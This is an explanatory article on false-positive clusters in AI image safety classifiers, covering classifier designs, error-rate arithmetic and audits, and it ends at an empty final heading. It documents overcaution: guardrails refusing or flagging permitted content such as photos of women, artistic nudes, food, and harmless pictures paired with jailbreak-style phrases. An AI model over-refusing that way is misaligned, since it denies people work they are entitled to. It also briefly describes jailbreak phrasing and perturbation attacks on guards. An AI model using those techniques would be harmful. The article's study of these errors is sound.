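# Finding Groups of Harmless Images That AI Safety Classifiers Wrongly Block

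## What is a false-positive cluster in a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a prompt or an image breaks a content policy, the written rules on what a service allows. Companies that run image generators use classifiers to decide which requests to accept and which pictures to show. Online platforms and the builders of large datasets use them to filter photographs. A false positive occurs when a classifier flags an item that the policy permits, as when someone uploads a holiday photograph or a Renaissance painting and gets a refusal. A false-positive cluster is a group of harmless items that share a feature a person can describe, such as exposed skin or a style of painting, and that the classifier flags far more often than other harmless items.

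Clusters matter because the same people meet the same error repeatedly. A swimwear seller or an art teacher may find a service nearly unusable even when its average error rate is low. A small percentage of images can also be a large number. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, and half a percent of that is 20 million.

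### The main kinds of classifier

Image safety classifiers differ mainly in how they judge a picture. The most direct design is a neural network trained on pixels. Developers collect images labelled, for example, "explicit" or "not explicit" and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, works this way. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of eight image safety classifiers, reports that NudeNet's training set held roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. A more recent example is the Freepik model, which *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses to measure sexual content in generated pictures. The model's developers fine-tuned an existing vision network on 100,000 synthetically labelled images, and it sorts pictures into four levels from "neutral" to "high".

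Other designs start from CLIP, a model that turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. Images and texts share one space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". A developer can leave CLIP unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, which takes far less data. LAION, an organisation that publishes very large image datasets, uses such a classifier, NSFW_Detector, to score its images for sexual content. Another, MultiHeaded, has five small classifiers, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and its developers needed only 800 labelled images to train them. Q16 replaces the small classifier with two text embeddings, one for "morally positive" and one for "morally negative", which its developers tuned on 2,941 labelled images. It assigns each new image to the nearer embedding.

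It is also possible to use CLIP with no labelled images at all, by measuring how close a picture lies to a list of forbidden concepts. The open image generator Stable Diffusion came with such a filter. Its makers did not document it, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed it from the public code. The filter computes the embedding e of a generated image and compares it with 17 fixed concept vectors c₁ to c₁₇. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

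cos(e, c) = (e · c) / (|e| |c|)

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold tᵢ, and the filter discards the image if cos(e, cᵢ) exceeds tᵢ for any of them. If the image is close to a concept on a separate "special care" list, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds. It can therefore block a harmless image near a special-care concept at a similarity it would otherwise allow.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, and developers can turn one into a classifier by asking it whether a picture is safe. Qu and colleagues did so with GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model of this type. Depending on which of three prompts they used, the model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, both defined below) ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. Classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. Developers have since fine-tuned smaller vision-language models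 for moderation, among them LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3 Vision. Most of these guard models learn one fixed policy during training, as a team at the Chinese company Ant Group notes in *SingGuard* (2026).

The team's own model, SingGuard, is a newer type that takes the written policy as an input each time it runs. In its fast mode it gives a label at once. In its slow mode it first works through the active rules one by one and writes out its reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models do the same for text only. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for new kinds of harm, nuanced subjects and cases where developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do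 better. Reasoning also takes so much time and computation that OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal reasoning model assesses. Older designs can therefore still run before newer ones, and their errors then affect what the newer ones receive.

A service can run a classifier on the prompt, on an image the user uploads, and on the generated image before the user sees it. Networks trained on pixels and the CLIP-based designs described above need an image, so they can check only the last two. Text models check prompts. A vision-language guard can check any of the three, and it can assess a prompt and an image together, which matters when each is harmless alone but the combination is not. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists checks on all three. The classifiers and refusals around a generative model together form its guardrail, and a harmless request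 has to pass every part of it. Over-refusal is any refusal of a harmless request by the guardrail, whichever part caused it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers compute a score s(x) for an item x and flag the item if s(x) is at least a threshold t. For example, *Large image datasets* (2020) examines the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition, using a classifier with five classes: drawings, hentai, neutral, porn and sexy. The classifier gives each class a probability, and the five probabilities sum to 1. The score is the sum of the probabilities for hentai, porn and sexy.

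A lower threshold catches more harmful images but also flags more harmless ones. LAION accepted this trade-off when it used CLIP to mark sexual content in one of its datasets. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) quotes LAION calling its estimate "pretty conservative, reducing false negatives at the cost of more false positives".

People outside a company often see a classifier's decision but not its score. A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, reproduces an error message that gives the stage of the block ("output") and the category ("sexual") but no score. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that researchers cannot compute some standard metrics for closed services because those metrics require probability scores.

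Once the threshold is fixed, every item falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. Three rates follow from these counts:

- False-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.
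- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.

The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It falls when either of the two is low, so a low score can mean that a classifier misses too many unsafe images or blocks too many harmless ones. Qu and colleagues separated the two errors for hateful images. Q16 had an FPR of 16.6% and missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V had an FPR of 42.5% and missed 14.4%. An FPR depends on which harmless images are counted, and these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because the team collected all its images, including the harmless ones, by searching with 158 keywords for unsafe content.

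Precision also depends on how common harmful images are. If they are rare, even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than true ones. Precision can improve substantially while recall stays about the same. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI has released a classifier for child sexual abuse material. The company estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Precision would therefore rise by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which agrees with the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. These figures describe a large overall improvement, but they don't show whether harmless family photographs are still a common error.

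### A slice that the averages hide

Machine-learning researchers call a subset of data with a shared property a slice. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* introduces a method for finding slices with many errors, and gives photographs of vintage cars within a large image collection as an example of a slice. A slice's false-positive rate is the fraction of its harmless items that the classifier flags.

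Suppose a classifier receives 1,000,000 harmless images and wrongly blocks 5,000 of them, including one in five of the 10,000 images that show people in swimwear.

| Harmless images | Number | Wrongly blocked | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear slice | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| All others | 990,000 | 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

The slice makes up 1% of the harmless images and suffers 40% of the false blocks. A swimwear picture is about 66 times as likely to fail as any other harmless picture. The overall rate hardly registers this, because it is an average in which each part counts according to its size. If w is the slice's share of the harmless images, then

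overall FPR = w × FPR(slice) + (1 − w) × FPR(rest) = 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.303% = 0.5%

If the traffic also includes 10,000 harmful images and the classifier catches 9,500 of them, recall is 95%. The classifier has then flagged 14,500 images in all, so precision is 9,500 / 14,500, or about 66%. With only 1,000 harmful images and 950 caught, precision would be about 16%, even though the slice and the FPR are the same. Precision therefore depends heavily on the amount of harmful traffic, and it does not show whose harmless images are flagged.

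A second, imaginary classifier also blocks 5,000 of the million harmless images and catches 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful ones, but its mistakes are spread evenly across the harmless images, so about 50 of them are images of swimwear. The two classifiers have the same FPR, precision and recall, so a developer who has only these three numbers cannot tell them apart.

Checking a random sample by hand does not help much either. In a sample of 1,000 harmless images, a reviewer would expect to find ten swimwear pictures and five wrongly blocked images, two of which show swimwear. The reviewer could easily dismiss two similar mistakes as coincidence. The pattern becomes visible in the full set of wrongly blocked images, where two in five show swimwear, but to assemble that set, someone must first determine which of the 14,500 flagged images are harmless.

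### Random and systematic errors

The second classifier's evenly spread mistakes are random errors, meaning that no describable feature of the images predicts them. They can be random in this sense even if the classifier gives the same image the same score every time, as many do. The first classifier's extra mistakes on swimwear are systematic errors, because a describable feature of the images, the swimwear, predicts them.

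False-positive rates (FPRs) vary between groups by chance alone. If every harmless image independently had a 0.5% risk of being blocked, a slice of 10,000 would contain 50 false blocks on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 60 would be unremarkable, but chance would practically never produce 2,000. Chance affects the rate more in small groups. In a group of 20 images, a single false block gives an FPR of 5%, ten times the average, and about one such group in ten would contain at least one false block by chance. Anyone who looks through thousands of small groups will therefore find many that seem bad.

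A high error rate alone does not make a group of images a cluster. The set of all wrongly blocked images has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 100%, but it is not a useful group because it may contain swimwear, butcher's shops and blurred photographs of cats. A cluster also needs coherence, the degree to which its members share one feature that a person can name. According to Stanford AI Lab, a slice discovery method, which is an algorithm that searches for such groups automatically, should find slices that contain many errors and correspond to a concept that people understand. The lab considers the second requirement particularly hard to meet. Coherence matters in practice because a developer who knows that the classifier wrongly blocks swimwear can collect more swimwear pictures, test a fix on new ones and warn the affected customers.

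A group counts as a cluster if its FPR is high enough compared with that of other harmless items, and how high is a matter of judgment. The FPR also depends on the classifier's threshold. If most harmless images score below 0.1 and swimwear pictures score between 0.4 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 blocks none of the swimwear pictures, but a threshold of 0.5 may block half of them, even though their scores haven't changed.

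### Why clusters arise

One cause of a false-positive cluster is a harmless feature that appears alongside harmful content in the training data. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to why the label applies. Stanford AI Lab recounts a well-known example, in which models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays turned out to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain yet. The same shortcut should also cause false alarms on recovered patients whose drains are still in place. Exposed skin can similarly cause false alarms in a nudity classifier, because it appears in nearly all pornography and in many innocent pictures. SingGuard reports that guard models with a fixed policy often learn "a shortcut between surface content patterns and fixed safety labels".

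Too few harmless examples of one kind can have the same effect. If almost every nude in the training set is pornographic, the classifier has few examples from which to learn the difference between pornography and artistic nudes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that false alarms on artistic nudes were most frequent for works made before the twentieth century, which would fit this explanation.

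Training sets can also lack whole types of image. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real photographs, and Qu and colleagues found that both did worse on AI-generated images. For sexual content, NSFW_Detector's F1 score fell from 0.783 on real pictures to 0.678 on generated ones, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596. MultiHeaded, whose 800 training images all came from image generators, scored higher on generated pictures (0.815) than on real ones (0.692). This is good evidence that the make-up of the training set matters. It is weaker evidence about false positives, because F1 combines false positives with misses, and many of the errors the team examined were misses in which the classifiers let through explicit pictures in a painted style.

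Automatic labelling can add to both problems. If the program that labelled NudeNet's 160,000 images made a consistent mistake about some type of picture, the network would have learned the same mistake.

Broad policy wording is a different kind of cause, because a classifier can apply its categories correctly and still block images that nobody meant to forbid. In the 2020 examination of ImageNet, the bikini category averaged 0.859 out of 1 because "sexy" counts towards the score in the same way as "porn". With an average that high, more than seven in ten of the pictures must have scored above 0.5, so a service that used 0.5 as its threshold would block most pictures of bikinis, whatever the circumstances. Not every picture in the category was innocent, since the examination confirmed 24 voyeuristic beach photographs among them.

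Written policies can be equally broad. Qu and colleagues took their definitions from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator and had a language model add examples. The resulting list includes "skull and crossbones" under hate, "nail-biting" under self-harm and "war and combat scenes" under violence. Read literally, it covers harmless images of pirate costumes and nervous schoolchildren, as well as pictures in most history books. People also disagree when they apply such definitions by hand. When three of the researchers labelled the images, their agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

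If a classifier takes the policy as an input, an operator can change the wording without retraining the model. SingGuard's training data includes images whose correct label changes from unsafe to safe when a rule is narrowed or given an exemption. In tests with changing rules, SingGuard's slow mode gave the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for a general vision-language model. An operator who adds an exemption for medical photographs or classical art therefore cannot assume that the classifier will apply it.

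## Which harmless images are known to be blocked too often?

Most of what researchers know about false-positive clusters comes from audits that start with a list of groups. An auditor collects images that a classifier should let through, sorts them by a label such as "woman" or "painted before 1800", and compares the false-positive rates (FPRs) of the groups. The evidence is strongest for photographs of women and for nudes in art. It is weaker for skin tone and age, and there is almost none for the colour of clothing. Tests from 2026 show that current guard models also very often flag harmless requests that look dangerous.

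### Photographs of women

The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) brought the problem to wide attention. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs of men and women through image-analysis tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses. Some of these tools score a picture for "raciness", or how sexually suggestive it is. Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a picture of men in underwear 14%. The journalists also tried a photograph from the US National Cancer Institute that shows how to do a breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible raciness score, Microsoft's labelled it "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". Microsoft's tool also labelled a photograph of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive, with 90% confidence.

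The journalists then posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In an hour, the women's picture got eight views and the men's got 655. LinkedIn may limit the reach of pictures with high scores, which would explain the gap, but a post's reach depends on many things, and LinkedIn did not confirm this explanation. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said her team's initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. The published scores are very high for some harmless pictures of women, but they can't settle the disagreement because they don't include an FPR for women or for men.

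*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured FPRs for three open classifiers of "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. NSFW-CNN is the five-class network from the 2020 examination of ImageNet. This time an image counted as flagged only if its "porn" score exceeded 0.7, so a high "sexy" score was not enough. CLIP-classifier is a small network that LAION trained on the CLIP embeddings of about 242,000 images. CLIP-distance is Stable Diffusion's filter with its 17 fixed concepts.

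The photographs came from two standard research collections. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) holds captioned pictures that a program gathered from the web, and MSCOCO holds labelled photographs of common objects in their surroundings. Human annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in some images from each collection, and their apparent age in GCC. Leu and colleagues kept only images in which all the people had the same label. They treated every picture as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. The table gives their results for GCC.

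| Group (number of images) | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (4,037) | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men (7,069) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin (8,607) | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin (1,048) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Children, 0–14 (745) | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Young people, 15–29 (2,535) | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Adults, 30–64 (2,980) | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
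| Seniors, 65 and over (223) | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

The CLIP-classifier flagged pictures of women at 28 times the rate of pictures of men. It flagged roughly 750 pictures of women and 47 of men, so chance cannot explain the difference. In MSCOCO the gap was smaller, with 5.1% of pictures of women flagged and 0.8% of pictures of men. Most of the flagged women were doing something ordinary, such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the flagged men had features that people associate with femininity. The classifier flagged only one of 11,685 control pictures without people.

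Of the other two classifiers, NSFW-CNN flagged few pictures of anyone, although in GCC it still flagged pictures of women about six times as often as pictures of men. CLIP-distance had a modest gap in GCC and almost none in MSCOCO, where it flagged 1.25% of pictures of women and 1.24% of pictures of men. A developer therefore cannot assume that every NSFW classifier has the same bias against women, or that a classifier with a small gap on one collection will have a small gap on another.

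The audit has two weaknesses. GCC's makers collected it loosely, and the team suspects that it contains more suggestive pictures than the other collections. If those pictures mostly show women, their content explains some of the gap. The team also had no harmful images to test, partly for ethical reasons, so it could not tell whether CLIP-classifier, which raised many false alarms, was also better at detecting pornography.

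Exposed skin is the obvious thing to hold constant in a comparison of women and men. *Bias at the End of the Score* offers a way to measure it. A program divides the visible person into regions and computes

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair),

where each term is an area in pixels. Facial skin does not count towards the top of the fraction, because otherwise every portrait would seem revealing. An auditor could use this measure to compare men and women who show the same amount of skin. Leu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

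This kind of bias also affects research that uses NSFW classifiers for measurement. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applied a standard detector to AI-generated pictures of men and women to measure how often image generators sexualise them. The paper acknowledges that such detectors tend to flag pictures of women more often. A higher flag rate for generated women could therefore come from the generator, the detector or both.

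### Skin tone and age

All three classifiers flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people at a higher rate than pictures of darker-skinned people, in both collections. There were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. In GCC, the rates for darker-skinned people are based on about 20 flagged images for CLIP-classifier, 17 for CLIP-distance and one for NSFW-CNN. The gaps for the two CLIP-based classifiers are too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

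The skin-tone gap may partly reflect gender. CLIP-classifier flags women so much more often than men that any group with more women will have a higher FPR. Gender alone would explain its whole skin-tone gap in GCC if women appeared in 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and 7% of the darker-skinned ones. Women appear in 36% of the pictures with a gender label, so 7% would be very low. Gender probably explains only part of the gap, but checking this would require results broken down by gender and skin tone together, which the audit does not report.

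The mix of men and women cannot be the main explanation for CLIP-distance's skin-tone gap. In GCC, its gender gap was 1.4 percentage points, so even if all the lighter-skinned people were women and all the darker-skinned people were men, we would expect a skin-tone gap of about 1.4 points. The actual gap was 3.6 points. In MSCOCO, CLIP-distance flagged men and women at the same rate but still flagged 1.6% of lighter-skinned people and 0.7% of darker-skinned people. Something else must contribute, which could be skin tone itself or differences in clothing, setting or activity.

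The age results need care because the paper's text contradicts its table. The text says that children had the highest rate for CLIP-classifier and people aged 15 to 29 had the highest for CLIP-distance. In the table, CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29 and 1.2% of those of children, while CLIP-distance flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children and 6.8% of those of young people. The table is the better guide because it gives the actual rates. Gender may also matter, since a group that was about 65% women would reach 12.3% on CLIP-classifier whatever its age.

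The flagged pictures of children included many babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy, which suggests that bare skin contributes to the flagging. The seniors group has only 223 pictures, so CLIP-distance's rate of 5.8% represents 13 pictures.

More recent evidence on ethnicity concerns refusals by vision-language models, a different part of a guardrail. *VISTA* (2026) compares how often six models declined to describe a person in a picture. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people, 36.6% of white people and 35.4% of Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused most often for Asian people (64.7%) and least often for Middle Eastern people (49.1%). The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. These results do not match the pattern Leu and colleagues found, since Qwen2-VL refused at nearly the same rate for Black and white people. They are also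 not evidence about sexual content, because many refusals were statements that people should not be judged by their appearance.

### Faces, food and hands

Labels can be used to find groups with high error rates but not the part of a picture responsible, so Leu and colleagues looked for that part with heatmaps. For the two CLIP-based classifiers, they used RISE, which repeatedly hides random regions of an image and records how the score changes. A region gets a "hot" colour if hiding it lowers the score. For NSFW-CNN, they used Grad-CAM, which calculates a similar map from the network's internal values.

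The heatmaps for CLIP-classifier centred on faces in almost every picture, including the more sexually explicit ones. In one photograph, a woman stood beside a man who was much more exposed, and the heatmap still centred on her face. This fits the gender gap in the table and suggests that bare skin matters less to this classifier than one might expect.

NSFW-CNN's false positives often showed hands, women's faces or people eating. The team could not tell whether the network had linked open mouths with sexual content or was responding to the close-up framing common in such pictures. CLIP-distance also flagged people eating, but its heatmaps highlighted the food. It flagged sausages and bananas, and in pictures of donuts the heatmap highlighted the hole, probably because some of its 17 concepts lie close to images with these shapes. Neither of the other classifiers flagged any pictures that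 showed only food.

These findings are useful hints about causes, but the paper gives examples and no counts, so we can't tell from it what share of the errors involves sausages or faces. A heatmap also shows which pixels were influential, but not what about them matters. A hot region over a woman's face could reflect her make-up, her expression or how the photographer framed her.

### Nudes in art

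A painting of a naked person is a harder case than a photograph of someone eating lunch, because it contains the nudity that these classifiers are built to detect. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* tested NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and the dating app Bumble's Private Detector on artistic nudes, all of which were assumed to be harmless. The artists' campaign Don't Delete Art supplied 143 contemporary works, by almost 80 artists, that online platforms had removed, and another 3,173 nudes came from the online collection WikiArt. The team also collected 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit to measure recall.

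| | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed contemporary works flagged | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes flagged | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornographic images flagged | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it is more permissive overall. Comparing NudeNet with OpenNSFW2 is more informative because they caught nearly the same share of pornography. OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many WikiArt nudes as NudeNet, so catching pornography doesn't require a high FPR on historical art.

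The WikiArt results also vary with the age of the work and the gender of the person depicted. Each cell in the next table gives the FPR for female nudes, then male nudes.

| Period | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1800 | 10.3% / 8.0% | 50.8% / 42.0% | 9.7% / 7.3% |
| 1800–1850 | 13.4% / 9.8% | 45.5% / 55.7% | 6.2% / 3.3% |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8% / 8.4% | 38.9% / 44.3% | 9.7% / 6.1% |
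| 1900–1950 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 36.9% / 34.0% | 8.1% / 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 31.0% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9% / 1.0% | 20.6% / 17.9% | 5.6% / 2.1% |
| All periods | 8.3% / 5.5% | 35.0% / 35.7% | 7.7% / 4.5% |

The effect of period is clearest for OpenNSFW2, whose flagging rate for female nudes falls steadily from 50.8% before 1800 to 20.6% after 2000. Realism may explain this trend, because many twentieth-century artists simplified or distorted the body. The 143 removed works also suggest that realism matters. They are all recent, but 67% are photographs or photorealistic drawings, and every classifier flagged them more often than the WikiArt nudes. However, this set contains only works that a platform had already objected to, so it probably has a larger share of borderline pictures than contemporary art as a whole.

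The gender gap is much smaller than the one Leu and colleagues found in photographs. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male nudes, while OpenNSFW2 flagged both about equally. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the WikiArt works, and 75 of those show at least one woman. The collection has about four female nudes for every male one, so it was to be expected that most of these works would show women.

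Eleven of those 81 works are by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, who has only 53 works in the collection. All three classifiers therefore flagged 21% of her nudes, compared with about 2% of everyone else's. Amedeo Modigliani has 54 works in the collection, and only three are among the 81. The paper treats this as evidence that classifiers censor some artistic styles more than others. Serebriakova's result is far too extreme for chance, but style is only one possible reason. An artist's works can also share subjects, poses and lighting, and the audit did not separate these from style.

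Vision-language models that accept instructions may still not follow them on art. *SafeVision* (2025), which introduces a guard model of the same name, describes a test with two opposite instructions, one to treat nude art as adult content and one to treat it as normal. The SafeVision model followed both, but GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 did not. The test covers only nude art and does not give an error rate for art in general.

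### Painted styles and AI-generated images

An experiment by Qu and colleagues makes it unlikely that classifiers block images simply for being paintings, which could otherwise explain the results on nudes. They took photographs of sexual or violent content that a classifier had correctly flagged and used Stable Diffusion to redraw them as oil paintings, at six strengths. They also rebuilt each photograph as a grid of smaller pictures. After removing variations whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally missed more of the unsafe pictures as the painted style got stronger, and larger grids had a similar effect.

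One of those classifiers was NudeNet, which the art audit also tested. A painted style seems to make at least this classifier less likely to flag an image. NudeNet probably flags painted nudes because of the bodies in them, and more realistic bodies would then cause more false alarms. But the number of originals is small, and a developer would need to test harmless paintings directly to be sure.

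It remains unclear whether classifiers wrongly block AI-generated images more often than real ones, because Qu and colleagues did not report separate FPRs for harmless images of each type. When a vision-language model refused to answer, they counted the refusal as "unsafe". This is reasonable if a refusal blocks the image in practice, but it means that GPT-4V's high FPR in the hate category may include refusals as well as mistaken judgments.

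*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares newer moderation systems from OpenAI, Google (ShieldGemma) and Amazon (Rekognition) with human labels on AI-generated images. It focuses on missed harm, especially stereotypes, which the systems detected barely better than chance. It treats the share of images the systems flag as a conservative estimate of the share that is harmful. This is reasonable only if misses outnumber false alarms, and the estimate does not help identify which harmless images the systems flag.

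### Harmless requests that look harmful

When a vision-language guard judges a picture together with its text, the wording can cause a false alarm with almost any picture. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models that judge text, images, audio and in most cases video. They collected phrases common in jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safety training. One phrase tells the model that the image shows an activity and asks for detailed steps to perform it. In a real jailbreak, the image would name a crime. They attached the phrases to random pictures from an ordinary test of image understanding, so nothing harmful remained.

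On average, the models flagged 46% of these harmless combinations. They flagged 17% when the same collection of pictures came with its original questions. The table shows results for five of the models, including how much they flagged of MM-SafetyBench, a set of real jailbreaks that supplied some of the phrases.

| Model | Ordinary questions flagged | Harmless pictures with jailbreak phrases flagged | Real jailbreaks flagged |
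|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2% | 37% | 85% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 12% | 25% | 65% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 21% | 74% | 93% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3% | 3% | 35% |

GuardReasoner flags most inputs that contain a jailbreak phrase, whether or not the picture is harmful. OmniGuard has a very low false positive rate but misses about two-thirds of the real attacks. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general-purpose model, distinguishes harmful from harmless combinations much better than GuardReasoner but still flags more than a third of the harmless ones.

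Safety training can make models block harmless images more often. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, it caught 92% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, but its FPR on harmless pictures with jailbreak phrases rose from 25% to 47%. A second model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, went from catching 34% of the attacks to 62%, while its FPR rose from 4% to 19%. Training on harmful examples may teach a model to associate the wording itself with danger, which would explain these increases.

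The same team also replaced the pictures in harmful requests with blank white images. Gemini-2.5-Flash, MiMo-V2.5, GuardReasoner and OmniGuard flagged almost none of the altered requests, but Qwen3-Omni-30B flagged 19% and the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 99%. Because the small model would have flagged nearly anything, an auditor who found a cluster in its output could easily draw a false conclusion about the pictures.

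The subject of a request can mislead a guard as well. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, tested six guards on 428 harmless pairs of an image and a text. The pairs come from a benchmark called MMSafeAware, whose makers chose them because the picture or the text may look unsafe alone while the combination is harmless. Some involve fictional scenes or works in the public domain. The guards' FPRs were:

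- PerceptGuard, the team's own model: 42.5%
- Shieldstral-1.0-3B: 56.1%
- Qwen3-Omni: 65.0%
- GuardReasoner-Omni: 66.6%
- SingGuard-4B: 68.2%
- Nemotron-Guard-3.5: 78.3%

Three of these guards also judged 75 less difficult pairs, which the team made by taking complex harmful requests and keeping only the safe parts. PerceptGuard flagged 5% of them, Qwen3-Omni 7% and GuardReasoner-Omni 12%. The much higher rates for MMSafeAware show that current guards do badly on a large group of harmless inputs, but they do not show how common such inputs are among real users.

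Very low published rates deserve the same caution. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses research in which attackers make tiny changes to ordinary photographs so that a guard blocks them. That research reports an FPR of 0.0% to 0.4% on the unchanged photographs. The rate is close to zero because the researchers first removed every photograph that the same guard flagged as unsafe and rewrote prompts that caused a false alarm.

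Image generators also refuse some harmless text prompts about nationality, ethnicity and religion. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generation, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of prompts about religion. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of all prompts. Not every prompt in the test is neutral, but the refused ones include a request to show Persian people "in terms of their social and cultural outlook".

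*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compares prompts across languages and countries. OpenAI's older DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in Chinese about China and 50% of those in Russian about Russia, even after many attempts, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. OpenAI's later GPT-Image models refused no more than 20% of prompts in any category and showed no such major differences. Neither test can show which part of the guardrail caused the refusals.

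### Clothing and colour

The best-known test of clothing is a small experiment in the same 2023 investigation by The Guardian. One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, photographed himself in long trousers with a bare chest, and Microsoft's tool gave the picture a raciness score below 22%. When he put on a bra, which covered skin that had been visible before, the score rose to 97%. When the bra hung beside him instead, the score was 99%, which suggests that the bra raised the score without making him look like a woman. The experiment tested only one man, one garment and one tool.

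The main lead on colour is an informal complaint on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In a discussion titled *False positives*, Dolfik reported that an open classifier from Falcons.ai was prone to false alarms on images with red tones, and attached eight examples. Someone from Falcons.ai agreed that flesh tones trigger false positives. Another user complained that the model treated nearly any picture of a woman as unsafe and hardly ever flagged men. Dolfik's complaint concerns colours anywhere in an image, and eight chosen examples cannot show whether the false alarms came from red or from something else the pictures might share.

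Clothing colour could plausibly affect which images are blocked, at least in older systems. Early nudity detectors counted the pixels whose colour fell within a range typical of skin, so a beige or reddish dress could count as bare skin. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) compares five such colour rules and gives false-positive rates from 6% to 42.5% for skin detection. *Human Posture Recognition and Gesture Imitation with a Humanoid Robot* (2020) describes a robot's vision system that mistook a scarf for skin, and recommends clothes that contrast with the wearer's skin.

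Modern classifiers learn their own features and may or may not have the same weakness. No controlled study appears to have tested whether clothing colour changes a safety classifier's decision. Such a study would need pictures of the same person in the same pose and garment, with only the garment's colour changed.

### Groups that nobody labelled

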